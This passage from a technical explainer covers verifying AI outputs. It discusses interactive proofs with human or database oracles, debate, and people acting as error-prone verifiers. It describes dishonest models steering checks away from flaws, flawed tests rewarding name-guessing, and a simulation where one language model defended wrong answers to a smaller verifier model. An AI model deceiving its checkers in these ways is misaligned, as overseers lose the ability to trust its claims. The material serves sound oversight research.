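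Tests can also reject correct work, so they may lack completeness too. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, uses tests to grade a model's changes. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had audited some of these tests and found that many rejected correct solutions. For that reason, and because models had seen some of the problems in training, OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value. A test may reject a correct change for using a different function name from the one in the test, for instance. Using such a test as the reward trains the model to guess the name.

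### How far does PAC verification reach?

The known protocols for PAC verification cover only fairly simple rules, such as single cutoffs, separate cutoffs for many laboratories, unions of intervals, and groups of rectangles in a few dimensions. For uniformly random inputs, there are also protocols for juntas and for functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients, such as small decision trees. There is also a protocol for constant-depth circuits with parity gates, but its guarantee is much weaker.

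Goldwasser and colleagues motivate their definition with the example of a company that trains a deep neural network for a client, but none of these protocols is for neural networks.

As with any class, the buyer needs no proof if the network's own loss is at most $\varepsilon$. This applies to many tasks where the input nearly always determines the label, such as reading printed digits.

If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no doubly efficient protocol can work for every data distribution when even the best network makes many errors. In a doubly efficient protocol, the honest prover and the verifier both run in polynomial time. Anyone with enough data could run both programs and get a nearly optimal model, so the protocol would also be an efficient agnostic learner. Stefan Tiegel showed in 2022 that, under the lattice assumption, no such learner exists for even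 a single artificial neuron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. This rules out such a protocol for single neurons, and therefore for larger networks that include them.

This doesn't rule out a protocol whose honest prover succeeds only on the kinds of data that occur in practice. But a seller who trained a network by gradient descent usually doesn't know whether a much better one exists, and so may have no claim to prove. The buyer would also need a lot of data if the protocol had to be sound for every distribution. A network's VC dimension $d$ is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. With a billion weights and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ is about 300 million examples, ignoring constants.

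It may be more realistic to prove the weaker claim that the seller's training steps were right for the buyer's population. Ngo and Kim's published certificates are for algorithms that learn by querying averages. Gradient descent on the whole population would qualify, because each component of a gradient is an average over the data. To check such a certificate, the buyer would have to recompute all the gradients on her own examples, so she would save data but not necessarily much computing time. She also wouldn't learn whether another training method would have produced a better network.

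## What if correctness depends on human judgement or outside data?

Suppose a developer trains a language model to draft contracts. To label a contract as good or bad, somebody has to judge every clause, and a long contract may have 1,000 of them. A simple procedure is to ask a lawyer about each clause and accept the contract if she approves them all, but no program can supply her answers.

Chen and colleagues treat the lawyer as an *oracle*, which a program can query but not inspect. A database, the web or a laboratory experiment can also be an oracle. The model's output is a claim that the procedure would accept the contract, and the verifier is meant to check this claim while asking the lawyer far fewer than 1,000 questions.

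### Why the usual proofs fail

In the sum-check protocol, the verifier ends by evaluating a polynomial at random numbers such as 5 and 7. If each clause is represented by a string of zeros and ones, the lawyer's verdicts define a function on those strings. But 5 and 7 don't represent any clause, so she has no verdict to give. Kilian's argument has a similar problem, because the prover must write out the whole computation as explicit operations.

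No cleverer protocol can work for every oracle. Suppose the lawyer would reject only clause 637. A dishonest prover can pretend that she would approve it and send the same messages an honest prover would send if she approved everything, so nothing in them points to clause 637. If the verifier asks her about 100 clauses and the bad one could be anywhere, the verifier misses it 90% of the time and accepts the contract, as it would accept a good one. Further conversation with the prover doesn't help, because the only evidence against the claim is the lawyer's answer about clause 637, which the verifier didn't ask for.

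*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this in general for an oracle whose answers are random. To check some computations of $t$ steps, the verifier must ask the oracle on the order of $t$ questions. This holds even if the verifier can talk to the prover at length, and even for arguments, which need to be sound only against efficient provers. Researchers had known since 1994 that the theorem IP = PSPACE fails when both parties can consult a random oracle, but that result left open whether an argument might still work.

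A lawyer's answers aren't random, and many procedures don't depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore look for assumptions about the procedure or the oracle that make a proof possible.

### Checking a few of the answers

Suppose a program asks an expert to sort 10,000 customer complaints by cause, and then reports the most common cause. If the expert attributes 3,000 complaints to the screen and 2,000 to the battery, changing 1% of the answers can't make the battery the most common cause. Chen and colleagues call a computation *$\varepsilon$-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's (here, the expert's) answers change.

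If the program's questions don't depend on earlier answers, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the program and lists all the questions and answers. The parties then carry out an interactive proof of proximity for the claim that this list makes the program accept. By the end, the verifier has picked on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ entries that it needs to read.
2. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.
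3. The prover uses Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's system to show that the program would really ask these questions.

Without step 3, the prover could swap an awkward complaint for an easier one and answer the wrong question truthfully.

If the claim is false, the program rejects the true list and, by robustness, every list that differs from it in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of places. The true list is therefore far from any list the program would accept, so a proof of proximity must reject it. Steps 2 and 3 ensure that the verifier is reading the true list.

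### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A program might ask whether a complaint concerns the battery and, if it does, ask whether the battery overheated. Step 3 no longer works for such follow-up questions, because they depend on the expert's earlier answers.

Using another proof of proximity to show that the follow-up questions fit the earlier answers would guarantee only that they fit *some* list close to the true list of answers. There may be many such lists, and the prover could choose among them after learning which entries the verifier will read.

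To prevent this, the prover begins by sending a *checksum* of the list for each level of questions. For example, suppose a list contains the numbers $y_1, \dots, y_5$ modulo 101, and the prover can get away with at most one false entry. The checksum can be the two sums

$$\sum_i y_i \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i i\,y_i .$$

Two lists that each have at most one false entry differ in at most two places, $i$ and $j$, by amounts $a$ and $b$. If their checksums match, then $a + b = 0$ and $ia + jb = 0$. Then $(i-j)a = 0$, so $a = b = 0$ and the lists are identical. So once the prover has sent the checksum, only one list with at most one false entry can match it. This holds no matter how much computing power the prover has, but a real checksum must grow with the number of false entries it has to allow for.

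Robustness is also harder to achieve when questions depend on earlier answers. Changing one answer can alter many later questions, and the output must withstand all the effects, even though the definition counts them as a single change.

The computational version is simpler. The prover commits to the whole list with a hash tree and uses Kilian's argument to show that the program accepts with those answers. The verifier opens $2/\varepsilon$ random entries and asks the oracle the same questions. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is 200 questions. If more than 1% of the listed answers were false, the chance that all 200 sampled answers were right would be at most 13%, and about 1,400 questions would reduce this to one in a million. These numbers stay the same whether the program asks ten thousand questions or a billion.

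The table lists the resources needed for a computation of depth $D$ with $d$ levels of dependent questions and an input of length $n$. It omits constants, most logarithmic factors and the extra resources needed for a smaller soundness error.

| Assumption | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | every prover | $1/\varepsilon$ | $D$ |
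| Robust, dependent questions | every prover | $d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, dependent questions | efficient provers | $1/\varepsilon$ | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | efficient provers | 1 | $\log n$ |

In all of these protocols, the honest prover can query the oracle without limit. If the oracle is a lawyer whose time the developer wants to save, the model has to predict her answers instead. Some predictions will be wrong, so the verifier has to allow a few mismatches and ask more questions, as in an audit of test scores.

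### Which judgements tolerate a few wrong answers?

The soundness proofs use robustness only when the claim is false, so they require only that a false claim stay false if a few answers change. The claim about the most common complaint meets this requirement if the leading cause is well ahead, but not if it leads by three complaints.

The contract fails the test because a single unacceptable clause in 1,000 makes it bad, and changing the answer about that clause would make it look good. The same is true of a security review in which an expert checks each part of a program for holes, since an attacker may need only one. Spot checks would suit a contract only if the developer could accept one with, say, fewer than 1% bad clauses.

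Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural for human judgement because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. That is a good reason to distrust such a result, but one bad clause can still be expensive.

They also suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This guards against individual mistakes, but it doesn't help the verifier find a single bad clause. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses. Changing three answers would reverse the verdict on the bad clause, so the result is robust only to two changes in 5,000, or 0.04%. The computational protocol would then use $2/\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ questions, as many as asking every lawyer about every clause.

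Robustness is useful only if each defect affects many answers. Each of the program's questions could be whether a random half of the contract contains a bad clause. A single bad clause would then change about half of the answers, so a few questions would expose it. But answering each question means reading 500 clauses, so two questions take as much work as reading the whole contract once.

### Oracles that are polynomials

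One wrong answer is easy to detect if the oracle computes a low-degree polynomial and can be queried at any point. Suppose the oracle computes $O(x) = x^2$ modulo 101, and a program queries it at 3, 5 and 7. The prover commits to two polynomials, $G(z) = 2z+1$ for the queries and $F(z) = (2z+1)^2$ for the answers. At $z = 1, 2, 3$ these give the queries 3, 5, 7 and the answers 9, 25, 49. The prover also gives an argument that the program accepts with these answers.

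The verifier then picks a random point, say $z = 10$, and has the prover open both polynomials there. $G(10)$ is 21, so the verifier asks the oracle for $O(21)$, which is 37, and compares it with $F(10)$. If the prover had claimed that $O(5)$ was 26, it would have had to commit to the degree-2 polynomial through 9, 26 and 49, which equals 75 at $z = 10$ instead of 37. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two of the 101 points, so one oracle query almost always detects the false answer. In practice the degrees are higher, but the field is so large that the chance of missing a false answer is negligible.

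Any database can be extended to such a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every record, so someone trustworthy has to compute it for the verifier. A lawyer can't do anything similar with clauses, because there is no clause "between" two others that she could judge.

### Relying on a signer or an opponent

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids both assumptions by having the oracle digitally sign each answer. The prover collects the signed answers and gives an argument that they are valid and make the program accept. The verifier never queries the oracle, and one bad clause is enough to expose a false claim, because the prover can't forge the lawyer's approval. The lawyer still has to judge every clause once, so the method saves work when many people need to check the same result, but not when the developer wants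 a single training label.

Signatures can also protect confidential data. A laboratory test may show that a new drug molecule has the claimed effect, but a buyer who repeats the test learns what the molecule is. Chiesa and colleagues prove that some computations with a random oracle have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier may do as much work as the computation takes. With signed answers, the buyer doesn't have to repeat the test.

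Chen and colleagues want to avoid the alternative, *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite claims before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. In the contract example, an honest opponent names clause 637 and the judge asks the lawyer one question. But the opponent has to find the clause, and in harder cases a dishonest model may give an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

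| Approach | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Debate | The two models are equally able and have the right incentives, and one of them is truthful |
| Robust computation | A false claim stays false when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers change |
| Low-degree oracle | A trusted party evaluates the polynomial at any point, and the prover can't break the cryptography |
| Signed answers | The signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the key secret, and the prover can't break the cryptography |

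Of these, only debate and signed answers suit a contract with one bad clause.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

Chen and colleagues treat the human's answers as correct by definition and let a program do the verifying. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person is the verifier and may carry out a check wrongly. Suppose a false claim passes a check with probability at most $q$ when the person does it correctly, and the person does so with probability at least $c$. Even if every mistake favours the prover, a false claim passes with probability at most

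$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q) .$$

For Freivalds' test with $q = 1/2$ and $c = 0.9$, the chance that one check accepts a false product is 55%. Bringing that chance below 5% takes six passed checks, instead of five with a perfect checker. Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

Several easy checks can still be better than one hard one. In a worked example, a person who multiplies 20 × 20 matrices directly is right 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product may pass 6.2% of the time. Five Freivalds checks with the same total effort reduce this to 3.3% while accepting a correct product at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it also meets the 5% target.

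Small checks don't help much when a claim can fail in only one place. For example, a conference schedule might have to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If it violates just one, a randomly chosen check has a 1% chance of testing that requirement. With $c = 0.9$, the organiser needs 332 random checks to pass to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%. Going through the whole list twice takes only 200 checks and finds the problem at least 99% of the time.

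The organiser may prefer to follow up suspicious answers, but a dishonest model can steer those questions away from the problem. The paper proposes mixing in random checks at a rate fixed beforehand and counting only the random checks' guaranteed chance of finding an error. If one question in five is random, the schedule requires 1,663 passed checks.

The value of $c$ must also hold for every way the model might present its evidence, including presentations that are accurate but confusing. People's average accuracy on such checks doesn't show that $c$ holds this widely, and the paper reports no experiments with people. Its simulations use a second language model as the verifier and don't prescribe which checks it should make. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been told to defend, and 18 when Sonnet was also told that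 the verifier was a smaller model. On harder questions, with Sonnet answering normally, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones.
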